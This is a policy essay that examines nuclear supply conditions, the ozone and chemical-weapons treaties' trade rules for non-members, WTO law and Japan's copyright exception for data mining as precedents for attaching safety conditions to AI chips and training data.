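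Safeguards inspectors do not check how carefully operators run their reactors. The IAEA publishes safety standards, but these bind a state only on projects the agency assists. That rule is probably the closest the nuclear system comes to a safety condition on an input, and it covers a small part of nuclear trade.

### From a promise to an inspection

President Eisenhower proposed the original bargain to the UN in his December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The nuclear powers would give uranium to an international agency, which would pass it on for medicine, farming and electricity. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the shared stock of uranium stayed small, and most supply went through contracts between two governments. Some early contracts set few conditions. In the 1950s, Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, requiring a promise of peaceful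 use but no inspections.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made inspection a condition of supply. Article III.2 forbids members to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or use it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards (quoted in full in a United Nations working paper, 2000). Members without nuclear weapons also accept safeguards themselves. The model for their agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities.

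These two rules left a gap because suppliers read Article III.2 as covering only the goods they sold. A state outside the treaty could buy a reactor, admit inspectors to that reactor, and run its other nuclear facilities without inspection. For two decades, states that refused to join the treaty could buy on easier terms than its members.

In May 1974 India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. The United States had told India in writing in 1970 that American materials were not for explosives, as Senator John Glenn recalled at hearings in the U.S. Senate (1980). There were no inspectors at the reactor, so the explosion was the first proof of the breach. The penalty was also weak, because although Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, the United States did not protest about the heavy water it had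 supplied and kept shipping fuel for another Indian plant.

The main suppliers responded by forming a group, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven states, among them the Soviet Union and France, which had stayed out of the treaty, agreed on a first set of export guidelines, and by 1977 the group had fifteen members. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) made the rules public. Buyers had to accept safeguards on what they bought and promise not to make nuclear explosives, and suppliers agreed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. But the guidelines were voluntary, and the members could not agree to demand safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities, so the gap remained.

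### New terms for existing customers

The United States then tried to close the gap alone. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978, the US nuclear regulator had to refuse fuel to any state without recognised nuclear weapons that had not put all its facilities under safeguards within two years. The President could overrule the regulator, but Congress then had 60 days to reverse his decision. Another section, reprinted as OpenJurist's *42 USC 2153c*, required the President to start renegotiating existing agreements.

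India was the first test. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply enriched uranium until 1993 for Tarapur, an American-built power station north of Bombay. The regulator refused India licences for two shipments of roughly 20 tonnes each. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, argued in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963 (*Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982).

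India also had leverage over the United States. Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford, told the senators that Tarapur's used fuel contained over 1,000 kg of plutonium, which is enough for about 125 bombs by the IAEA's measure. India maintained that if the fuel stopped coming, it could do anything it wanted with that plutonium, which Rowen called blackmail. By cutting off supply, the United States might therefore have lost its existing controls as well as its customer.

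The Carter administration decided to ship the fuel anyway. A State Department official told The Christian Science Monitor that a major factor was the wish for closer ties with India during the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran (*India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium*, 1980). Senator Abraham Ribicoff warned that other buyers would ask for the same exemption, and Glenn thought the law would need rewriting to reflect that Washington was deciding case by case. According to Rao, one of the two shipments arrived, and then the supply stalled.

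In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over as supplier on the 1963 terms. France had no objection to India reprocessing the fuel, which removed one of India's two disputes with Washington. The other, over safeguards after 1993, continued with France. France supplied Tarapur until its contract ended in 1993, then stopped because India still refused safeguards on all its facilities. Some Indian officials dismissed this as a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). India did not sign, and later got fuel from China and Russia.

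The inequality C < p × (V − S) failed at Tarapur because C was very large and V − S was small. Accepting safeguards on all its nuclear facilities would have meant India giving up the option of building weapons, which made C large. French uranium was as good as American uranium, so S was close to V. The case also raised q, the chance of losing access without breaking the agreed terms, for every other customer of the United States, because it showed that a buyer could lose its supply under a law passed 15 years after the contract.

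Western Europe resisted more quietly. The 1978 Act required agreements to give the United States a right to consent before a buyer reprocessed American fuel, but the agreements with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, did not include this right. Euratom agreed in 1978 to hold talks, which under the Act allowed fuel exports to continue for two years. For exports to continue after that, the President had to certify each year that ending cooperation would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims. The White House (1995) was still explaining this arrangement to Congress 17 years after the Act.

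Later in 1995, Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, presented a new agreement that gave long-term advance approval for reprocessing. The United States could suspend the approval if safeguards or physical security fell short of American legal standards. The United States thus gained its right of consent and immediately gave that consent. Most Euratom members relied on it for their defence, but they had their own reprocessing plants, and the United States did not want to fall out with its allies.

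The Act has worked better on new customers. Any country that wants American reactors must sign a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, and accept nine conditions, which are listed by the Arms Control Association (2026), a US group that campaigns for arms limits. Safeguards on supplied material last for ever, which settles the question that India and France argued over. The United States must consent before the buyer enriches, reprocesses or passes on the material, and can demand it back if the buyer explodes a device or breaks its safeguards agreement. The agreement authorises trade but does not guarantee supply, because the regulator must still license the exports (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

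### Closing the gap, then making an exception

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a secret weapons programme. This led the suppliers to agree in Warsaw the next spring, 18 years after India's test, on a condition the Americans had wanted in the 1970s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) declared that significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons would require safeguards on all of the buyer's current and future nuclear activities.

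NTI's profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes two exceptions to the new rule. The rule did not apply to contracts made by 3 April 1992, so the suppliers avoided another dispute like Tarapur. It also let them sell whatever was essential to the safe operation of an existing facility. The suppliers made this second exception because denying a reactor parts can make it more dangerous, and Russia relied on it when it sold fuel for Tarapur in 2001. Cut-offs meant to promote AI safety could have a similar effect, since a company that lost its chips might use less of its remaining computing power for safety tests.

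Iraq had also shown that accounting for declared material does not reveal hidden plants. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to related sites with no nuclear material and lets them request access to undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association reports that 144 states and Euratom have ratified an additional protocol.

In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the suppliers exempted India from the 1992 rule. India kept its weapons and its military plants, and agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. The suppliers' earlier refusal to trade had hurt India. World Nuclear News' *India's first large uranium deal* describes a fuel shortage that had forced Indian reactors to run below capacity. But the harm did not persuade India to give up the bomb, which suggests that even a fairly large V − S has little effect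 when the demand concerns what a government sees as its survival.

Supporters of the exemption could fairly point to the extra reactors under inspection. Critics saw India, whose test had prompted the group's creation, getting most of what it wanted by waiting 34 years. Commercially, the exemption turned out badly for the United States. France and Russia sold India uranium, but no American company has sold it a reactor since, according to the Arms Control Association.

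### Two buyers that agreed

South Korea contracted in the mid-1970s to buy a reprocessing plant from France while it was pursuing a weapons programme. The United States threatened to withhold support for a reactor that South Korea wanted, and warned that the wider relationship was at stake. Canada, which was also selling Seoul a reactor, pressed it to cancel the plant too. South Korea did so in January 1976. About 40,000 American soldiers were stationed in the country, so defying the United States would also have put its security at risk. The case fits Miller's finding that the threat of sanctions mostly deterred states that depended on the United States.

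Maintaining the concession has taken work for 50 years. South Korea's later 123 agreement let it enrich uranium to below 20% if a joint commission agreed, but for years the United States opposed any use of that clause. President Trump dropped the opposition in November 2025, and the two governments are now negotiating the scope of a Korean enrichment programme that would not use American technology.

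In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised never to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. This goes further than American law requires, and American officials and legislators call it the "gold standard". The country had no enrichment or reprocessing plants to close, and buying fuel abroad is cheaper for a small programme than making it, so it gave up little and gained international trust. The American condition worked even though the UAE bought its reactors from a South Korean builder.

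The Emirati promise also depended on the terms its neighbours received. The agreement allows Abu Dhabi to ask for new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state a better deal. The United States signed such a deal in July 2026.

### The Saudi agreement

The United States and Saudi Arabia had negotiated on and off for more than a decade. The talks stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. The Trump administration dropped both demands, announced an agreement on 22 July 2026 and sent it to Congress on 24 August.

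The 30-year American-Saudi deal allows the sale of American AP1000 reactors worth tens of billions of dollars and provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment in Saudi Arabia. If both governments then agree, a plant could enrich uranium to 5%, the usual level for power reactors, and after another study to 20%, from which reaching weapons grade takes relatively little more enrichment. The deal uses a bilateral safeguards agreement instead of the Additional Protocol. This agreement gives IAEA inspectors access at 24 hours' notice, but only to sites of joint American and Saudi work. If a question remains after a visit, the parties consult, but inspectors have no stated right to visit other sites.

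The strongest reason for accepting these terms is competition from other suppliers. Saudi Arabia has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors, and the Arms Control Association itself expects American reactors to cost more and take longer to build. An agreement with weak inspections may be better than a Russian reactor with no American involvement.

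The Arms Control Association replies that competition is much weaker for enrichment than for reactors. Neither Russia nor China has given Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with it. Since 2011, the suppliers' guidelines have required the Additional Protocol, or an equivalent arrangement, for such sales. Russia's state company also prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life, so it has no reason to help a customer make its own. This seems right, and it means the United States gave up its demand on the one item for which it faced little competition. In a second paper, published on 30 November 2026, the Association adds that other suppliers may now make similar exceptions for their own friends.

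The day after the deal was announced, Trump wrote that it was subject to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The deal's text contains no such condition, but AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reports that White House officials still insist on it.

The agreement takes effect unless Congress blocks it within a review period of 90 days of continuous session. AGSI expects it to take effect in December 2026. On 1 December, two Democratic senators said they expected a vote within days on a resolution to block it. The resolution is unlikely to pass both chambers, according to *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Democrats take control of Congress in January and could still attach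 conditions to individual exports, as an earlier Congress did with nuclear exports to China.

### What carries over to AI

The five negotiations only partly fit the usual explanation for success, which is that a few suppliers act together, the buyer depends on the supplier for protection as well as fuel, inspectors can count the material, and the terms come before delivery.

| Buyer | Demand | Other suppliers | American military protection | Timing of the demand | Result |
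| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Cancel a reprocessing plant | France, but the US and Canada pressed together | Strong | Before delivery | Accepted |
| India, 1978–93 | Safeguards on all facilities | France, later others | None | 15 years after the contract | Refused |
| Euratom, 1978–95 | American consent to reprocessing | Its own plants | Strong for most members | After the contracts | Consent in advance |
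| UAE, 2009 | No enrichment or reprocessing | Several for reactors | Considerable | Before the first reactor | Accepted |
| Saudi Arabia, to 2026 | Additional Protocol, no enrichment | Four foreign bidders for reactors | Considerable | Before delivery | US dropped the demand |

Protection does not explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed, since Euratom's members and Saudi Arabia also had it. Setting terms early did not guarantee success, though setting them late failed both times. How burdensome the demand is for the buyer and how much the supplier wants the deal seem to explain the outcomes at least as well. Five cases are too few to be sure, and they exclude the many states that accepted the standard terms without a dispute.

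Controlling AI chips would require fewer suppliers to cooperate than controlling reactors does. Five governments could control the chip supply chain, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members. But a small coalition can still fail the way the nuclear group did, through the actions of its most powerful member. The United States wrote much of the group's rule book, then led the effort to exempt India, and has now offered Saudi Arabia terms that depart from the group's guidelines. A coalition on AI inputs would need some protection against its own leader, such as a rule that exceptions require every member's consent, though the nuclear group already works by consensus and still exempted India.

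Many of the countries that buy American chips depend on the United States for their security, but China does not. Suppliers also depend on buyers. Carter shipped nuclear fuel to India because he wanted its friendship, and a government that wants military bases or investment from a chip buyer will find it hard to withhold chips over a badly run safety test.

New supply conditions are easier to introduce for AI chips than for reactors. A reactor runs for 40 years or more, so a new rule conflicts with old contracts, whereas a frontier developer needs new chips every few years. Whoever controls the chip supply could copy the 1992 rule by exempting existing contracts and applying new terms only to the next generation of chips. The buyer would keep its old chips and every model it had trained on them, much as India kept its plutonium.

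The analogy is weakest on counting. Critics object that chips, unlike plutonium, have a vast range of civilian uses. Nuclear technology also has both civilian and military uses, but inspectors can measure the difference, because uranium for most power reactors is below 5% enriched and uranium for weapons is usually around 90%. The same AI chip can run a hospital's scheduling software or help train a dangerous model, and nothing about the chip shows which. Refusing to sell chips also costs the exporter far more ordinary business than refusing to sell nuclear supplies, which makes the threat harder to believe. Covering only very large clusters, as Belfield's scheme does, partly addresses these problems. But a count of chips would then show who was able to train a powerful model, not how carefully they did it, just as IAEA accounts don't show the state of a reactor's cooling system.

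A related objection is that a country can use nuclear power without building a bomb, whereas the AI capabilities customers pay for are often the same ones that cause the worry. This is a serious problem for demands that limit how capable models may become, because they require the buyer to give up the product itself. A government that expects AI to bring decisive power would probably respond as India did. The objection matters less for testing, incident reports and protection of model weights, which take a developer some time and money but leave it with the product. These requirements more closely resemble the Emirati promise.

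The analogy fails almost completely for data. Nuclear accounting works because material that goes to one place has to leave another. If the plant in the example should hold 520 kg and holds only 400, inspectors can tell that 120 kg is missing. A developer that copies a dataset leaves the original where it was, so an inspector who checked the owner's records every day would find nothing missing.

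## Trade limits on non-members in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Members of each treaty agreed in advance to limit trade in certain goods with every state that stayed out, whereas nuclear suppliers deal with one buyer at a time and can make exceptions for favoured buyers. Lawyers call these limits non-party trade restrictions, and Trager and colleagues propose something similar for states without AI certification. Nearly every state has joined both treaties, but the trade rules are only one possible reason.

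### The ozone rules

In the 1980s, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and cleaned circuit boards with them. CFCs are cheap and don't burn or poison people, but they drift into the stratosphere and break down the ozone that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A tonne does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a country that gave up CFCs on its own might achieve little. Its factories could also move abroad and ship their goods back.

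The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich members to halve their production and consumption of the five main CFCs by 1998. Members later replaced this target with a near-total phase-out by the end of 1995. Poorer members got ten extra years. Article 4 phased in trade bans on states that did not join, and the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes the stages in detail.

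- From January 1990, members could not import the main CFCs, or the fire-fighting gases called halons, from non-members.
- From January 1993, they could not export these chemicals to non-members. The 1987 text had banned such exports only for poorer members and relied on an accounting rule for rich ones. A country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, so one that makes 100 tonnes and exports 30 has consumed 70. If the 30 tonnes went to a non-member, the rule put its consumption at 100, which might break its limit. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 extended the outright ban to everyone.
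- In May 1992, a list of products containing the chemicals took effect, and members had a year to ban imports of them from non-members. The list covered six groups of goods, including refrigerators, aerosols and car air conditioners.
- By 1994, members had to decide whether they could also ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics. Their expert panel advised against it in 1993, because traces would be very expensive to find in some products and impossible to find in others. Members dropped the idea.

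Article 4 also asks members to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-members, but exempts equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals or developing substitutes.

Under paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol's current trade provisions (UNEP, *Article 4*), a non-member can keep trading with members if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the limits and has submitted data to show it. Under paragraph 9, a state that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical only. Members can therefore add new chemicals without expelling states that have not accepted the new limits.

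South Korea's breach under paragraph 9 came to light through its own export figures. It reported exporting 37 tonnes of HCFCs, a less damaging substitute for CFCs, in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a state that had not accepted the limits on them. According to UNEP, the members found Korea in breach but took no further action because it promised to stop.

### Why states joined

The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade rule was responsible for much of the ozone treaty's success. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), which compares the treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, explains why the threat to restrict trade was believable. A member that barred a non-member's CFC refrigerators protected its own manufacturers, who had paid to switch away from CFCs, and kept production from moving abroad. Carrying out the threat therefore helped the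 country that made it, unlike a refusal to sell chips. Barrett writes that members never had to impose the restrictions. The bans did take legal effect, but so many states joined that few non-members remained.

The penalty for staying out of the ozone treaty grew as more countries joined. Suppose a country earns $20 million a year from exporting refrigerators, and switching to CFC-free models would cost it $8 million a year. If members buy 30% of its exports, staying out costs it $6 million a year, so it stays out, but if they buy 50%, staying out costs $10 million, so it joins. Joining becomes the better choice once members buy more than 40% of its exports, and each country that joins brings the others closer to that point.

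South Korea is the best-documented case. Its CFC production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined on 27 February 1992, according to UNEP. Financial aid does not explain the decision well, since early estimates of Korea's costs were far higher than any likely payment, and Korea later agreed to a request not to draw on the treaty's fund.

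Most of Korea's electronics were made with CFCs but did not contain them. Korea was therefore worried about the ban on such products, which members abandoned as unworkable the year after Korea joined. A threat can evidently work before anyone has checked whether it is enforceable, but a second treaty could not count on that.

The trade rule was not enough to persuade most poorer countries to join. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before June 1990, when members meeting in London agreed to create a fund. India and China, which had large home markets and almost 40% of the world's people, had made clear that they would not join without money. The Multilateral Fund pays the extra costs that poorer members incur in meeting their obligations, and a committee with equal numbers of rich and poor members approves its projects. Rich members set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million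 to cover India and China. By July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion.

In the OECD's account, which fits the refrigerator example, the fund paid India and China to join, and this made the market outside the treaty so small that almost every other country was better off inside. The timing can't confirm this account, because the first import ban and the promise of money both date from 1990. Some countries also quickly built CFC plants to qualify for more compensation from the fund.

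Others doubt that either measure mattered that much. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that countries' cuts in the late 1980s were consistent with self-interest. National income and two measures of how much a country valued the environment explained most of the variation in the cuts. Sunstein (2019), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States and some other countries stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, built a statistical model in which each country's decision to ratify could depend on other countries' decisions, and rejected free riding as a motive for staying out. That might mean there was little free riding to deter, or that the trade rule had already deterred it.

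Substitutes also turned out to be cheaper than expected. Industry had argued that there were no affordable alternatives, but American consumers saved an estimated $165 million a year because aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbon propellants. Chinese refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, while the firms that had gone CFC-free increased theirs. This happened before the import ban on refrigerators took effect, so buyers were probably already turning away from CFCs. World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade (Dugoua, 2021).

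Good substitutes for CFCs made the ozone treaty's rules cheaper to obey, so almost any penalty was enough, whereas good substitutes for chips weaken the penalty of losing access to them. The treaty itself helped lower the cost of compliance. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, said in October 1986 that alternatives could be on the market within about five years if the incentives were right, and the treaty provided them. Barrett adds that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements.

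The rich countries would probably have made much of their early cuts anyway. The trade rule seems to have mattered most for exporters like Korea, and the fund for countries with big home markets. In *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022) found that countries that liberalised trade ratified later amendments faster, which is some evidence that trade mattered. Barrett does not think the treaty is easy to copy. He calls its starting conditions unusually favourable, and warns that punishments usually become less believable as they become harsher and that trade bans supporting an unfair agreement could start a trade war.

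### The chemical weapons rules

Many chemicals that can make a weapon also have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts them into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Rautenbach and Kumar, two officials of the treaty's enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), describe the rules for each schedule in *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

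Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and chemicals that can be made into them in one step. Members may trade these only with each other, for medical, pharmaceutical, research or protective purposes, and both sides must notify the OPCW 30 days before a transfer. A member can't hold more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make mustard gas but also to dye textiles. The convention has barred its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members since 29 April 2000, three years after it came into force. During those three years, exporters had to obtain an end-use certificate instead. The ban exempts consumer goods and products that contain only a small amount of a listed chemical.

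Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and was a weapon in the First World War. Members may still sell these chemicals to non-members, but the buyer's government must certify their types, quantities, uses and users, and must promise that nobody will resell them or use them for weapons. Like the early nuclear contracts, the certificate does not require inspections.

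The checks are imperfect even among members. The importing and exporting countries both declare their trade, and the OPCW compares the figures, which often disagree. One country may record a shipment in December and the other in January, or a clerk may confuse units of weight. Members did not agree on what counted as an import until 2008. Many also have not passed all the necessary laws. In July 2024, 27 years after the convention took effect, about 70% of members had full rules for reporting transfers of listed chemicals, according to the OPCW (2024).

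In the United States, supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention used its trade rules as an argument for joining. As the Senate debated ratification in early 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in sales. The association was lobbying for ratification, and the sum was only around 1% of the industry's exports. The Senate approved the convention five days before it came into force. The United States was easier to persuade because Congress had already decided in the 1980s to destroy the country's chemical weapons. Still, staying out would have meant lost sales even for the most powerful state in the world, which could not have bullied other members one by one into keeping the trade open.

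Taiwan has faced the same penalty but cannot avoid it by joining the convention, because only states can join and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as one. Its textile firms cannot legally import thiodiglycol from a member, and its buyers of phosgene need government certificates. The convention has 193 members, so there are almost no other countries to buy from. Unlike Article 4, the convention has no exemption for outsiders that comply, so the penalty cannot change Taiwan's behaviour, since Taiwan could meet every requirement and still lose the trade.

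### What AI controls could copy

| Design feature | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goods | Named chemicals and six groups of products containing them | Chemicals in three schedules |
| Main checks | Annual reports, import and export licences | Declarations by buyer and seller, inspections |
| Membership | Open to any state | Open to any state |
| Outsiders that comply | Can be exempted | No exemption |
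| Payment | Multilateral Fund | No comparable fund |

Chips and chip-making machines would be easy to list, and the chemical weapons treaty's three schedules suggest how. Members could keep the equipment for the largest AI clusters among themselves, sell smaller quantities to outsiders with end-use certificates, and leave ordinary chips unrestricted. The list would need frequent changes, and members of the chemical weapons treaty did not add to Schedule 1 until 2019, which would be too slow for chips. Under the ozone treaty, once members agree to tighten the limits on a chemical already listed, the change binds all of them within six months without a new round of ratification.

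Customs officers can check crates of chips, though smugglers would still get some through. Illegal trade in CFCs reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the 1990s, partly because dealers could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal to trade. The ozone treaty's members responded with a system of import and export licences. Customs officers can't check rented computing power, because only data crosses the border.

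Bans on AI products would run into the problem that defeated the ban on goods made with CFCs. If a phone has an AI model built in, a regulator could ask the maker which one it is. But a drug or film designed with the help of an untested model contains no trace of it. Trager and colleagues' proposed import ban covers products that incorporate AI, which seems about as far as such a ban could go.

Limiting trade in chips also reduces harm less directly than limiting trade in CFCs did. CFCs themselves damaged the ozone layer, so every tonne that members kept out of trade was a step towards the goal, whereas a chip causes no harm until someone uses it badly. Withholding chips from a state without testing rules denies them to its careful developers as well as its careless ones, and improves safety only if the state changes its rules or its developers can train less.

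Open membership would be easy to copy and would reassure buyers. A country that joined the ozone treaty regained its trade by right, but states certified under Trager and colleagues' proposal would have no such right. The coalition's entry rules would have to allow for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but could not join a treaty open only to recognised states. The World Trade Organization (WTO) solved this problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory.

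The exemption for outsiders that comply is probably the most useful provision in either treaty. It lets a government follow the safety rules without signing a treaty its public dislikes, and lets the coalition say it is punishing countries for their conduct rather than for not joining. The exemption requires a body that can judge whether an outsider complies, which is easier for tonnes of CFCs than for the quality of a safety test. The ozone treaty also exempts recycling equipment and substitutes from its trade limits. Similarly, members of an AI agreement could keep supplying computing power for safety testing to states they had otherwise cut off.

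A fund would cost little if the demands were modest. In the earlier example, testing cost a company $0.3 billion against $10 billion in earnings, and a coalition could pay part of that or build shared laboratories for countries that have none. It would have to avoid basing payments on how many risky projects a country had, which would repeat the mistake made with CFC plants. The precedent is of little use for demands to limit AI's capabilities, because India and China asked to be paid for switching refrigerants, not for giving up something they thought decisive.

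### Would world trade law allow it?

Trade bans on non-members conflict with several basic rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds WTO members. Article XI prohibits most bans on imports and exports. Article I requires a member to give every other member the best treatment it gives anyone, and Article XIII requires any restrictions to apply equally to all members. If country A sells chips to certified countries but refuses to sell them to country B, B can complain under all three.

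A country whose ban on trade with non-members broke the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) would need an exception. Article XX of the GATT allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, to conserve exhaustible natural resources, or to enforce laws that are themselves consistent with the agreement, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same conditions or disguise protectionism. The OECD lists several features of the ozone treaty that would help its trade bans qualify. Members relied on joint scientific assessments, the bans were one part of a larger package, and non-members that complied with the treaty's controls could keep trading. This has not been tested, because no government has brought a dispute over the treaty's trade rules. In 1997 there were only 24 non-members, none of them a significant producer or consumer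 of the controlled substances.

An AI coalition could copy those features, but its scientific case would be weaker. Governments agreed on what CFCs did to the ozone layer but do not agree on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. WTO judges have also refused to treat a trade ban as necessary for health when a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. A complainant would say that the coalition could test foreign models before allowing their sale.

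How the coalition treated different countries would also matter. The United States once barred shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a condition could qualify under Article XX, but ruled against the United States, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some exporters and not others. The Appellate Body approved a revised version of the measure in 2001. Chip deals that differ from country to country, as in Winter-Levy's strategy of leverage, would be much more open to this objection than a single set of terms that any state could meet.

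Governments that restrict technology usually prefer Article XXI, which lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests. The exception covers nuclear materials, military supplies, and measures taken in war or another emergency in international relations. When China complained about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO. In a 2019 case about Russia's limits on goods crossing its territory, however, a panel had held that judges can check whether an emergency exists.

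Article XXI suits security demands better than safety demands. A rule against passing chips to an army fits its wording, but a rule requiring a company to report accidents or test a chatbot does not, unless the coalition can show that an untested model is a security threat. A holder that made both kinds of demand could also weaken its defence, because a complainant might ask why chips that were too dangerous to export became safe once the buyer hired an auditor.

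Two gaps in enforcement make WTO law less of an obstacle to these trade limits. The Appellate Body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because it had too few judges, so governments that lose a case have been able to stall the ruling by appealing. Treaty members also rarely sue each other over the treaty's terms, so complaints would come from non-members, whose number falls as more states join.

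## The copyright exceptions of Japan and Singapore

Anyone can download most AI training data, so governments cannot hold it at customs as they can chips. They can usually grant or refuse the legal right to copy it, however. Japan and Singapore grant that right more freely than almost any other country, through text and data mining (TDM) exceptions to their copyright laws. Neither country has made its exception conditional on the safety of the resulting model, although both could.

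### Why training needs permission to copy

A developer copies works several times when training a model. It downloads web pages, books and pictures, removes duplicates and errors, converts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), moves the data to fast storage, and feeds it to the model in batches, adjusting the weights after each one. Copyright doesn't protect information, but a developer must copy an article even if it wants only the information in it. Ueno (2024) explains in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* that putting a work into a computer counts as reproduction under Japanese law, so a company can infringe copyright without showing the copy to anyone outside.

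Without a copyright exception for text and data mining, an AI developer needs a licence from each owner or has to rely on a general defence such as American fair use, whose limits courts work out case by case. Suppose a developer wants 20 million articles and photographs that belong to 500,000 owners. If tracing each owner and agreeing terms cost only $100, the total would be $50 million before any licence fees, and the dataset would lack the works of owners who never replied. The exception removes that cost, so for the developer it works as a form of access.

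A copyright exception is a weaker form of access than a chip shipment, though. The state withholds only protection from lawsuits, so a developer that is refused permission to copy can still reach the files and copy them illegally or in another country.

### Japan's non-enjoyment test

In 2009 Japan became the first country to adopt a text and data mining (TDM) exception. Parliament replaced it in 2018 with Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which took effect in 2019. Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, covered this change in an earlier article, *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*. Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work" nor to let someone else enjoy them. It lists data analysis as one such purpose. A company has a non-enjoyment purpose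 if it copies 10,000 novels to train a translation model, but not if it copies them for its staff to read.

Japan's exception covers companies as well as universities, and commercial products as well as research. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and the developer doesn't need lawful access to what it copies. According to Chambers' guide for lawyers, *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), developers may also annotate works and pass whole datasets to others. Ueno has for years called Japan a "paradise for machine learning".

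Article 30-4 has two main limits, one of which concerns mixed purposes. In March 2024, a committee of Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs concluded in its General Understanding on AI and Copyright that the exception does not apply when the purpose of using a work includes enjoyment as well as analysis. Its example is a developer that further trains an existing model on certain works so that the model will reproduce all or part of them. The General Understanding is guidance, not law, but lawyers treat it as the main statement of how Article 30-4 works.

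A developer's purpose is hard to prove, so the committee had to decide what counts as evidence. It concluded that occasional reproduction of training material is not evidence of why the developer trained the model, but that reproducing it "remarkably frequently" is one sign of a purpose of enjoyment. Ueno, a committee member, says the committee added "remarkably" after he warned that developers might otherwise feel obliged to prevent any frequent copying. This is the closest Japanese copyright law comes to a rule about how a model behaves, because what a finished model does can affect whether the copying used to train it was legal. A safety condition would have to work the same way.

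The other limit is a proviso that the exception does not apply where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature of the work and how the developer uses it. The clearest case is a database that its owner sells for data analysis, because copying it for free harms that market. A more contested case is a model trained only on one creator's work, such as the films of Studio Ghibli, to produce pictures in the same style. Copyright doesn't protect a style, and on the conventional view, competition from works that share only a style does not trigger the proviso. Some commentators argue that this kind of training could still harm the creator's future sales enough to trigger it.

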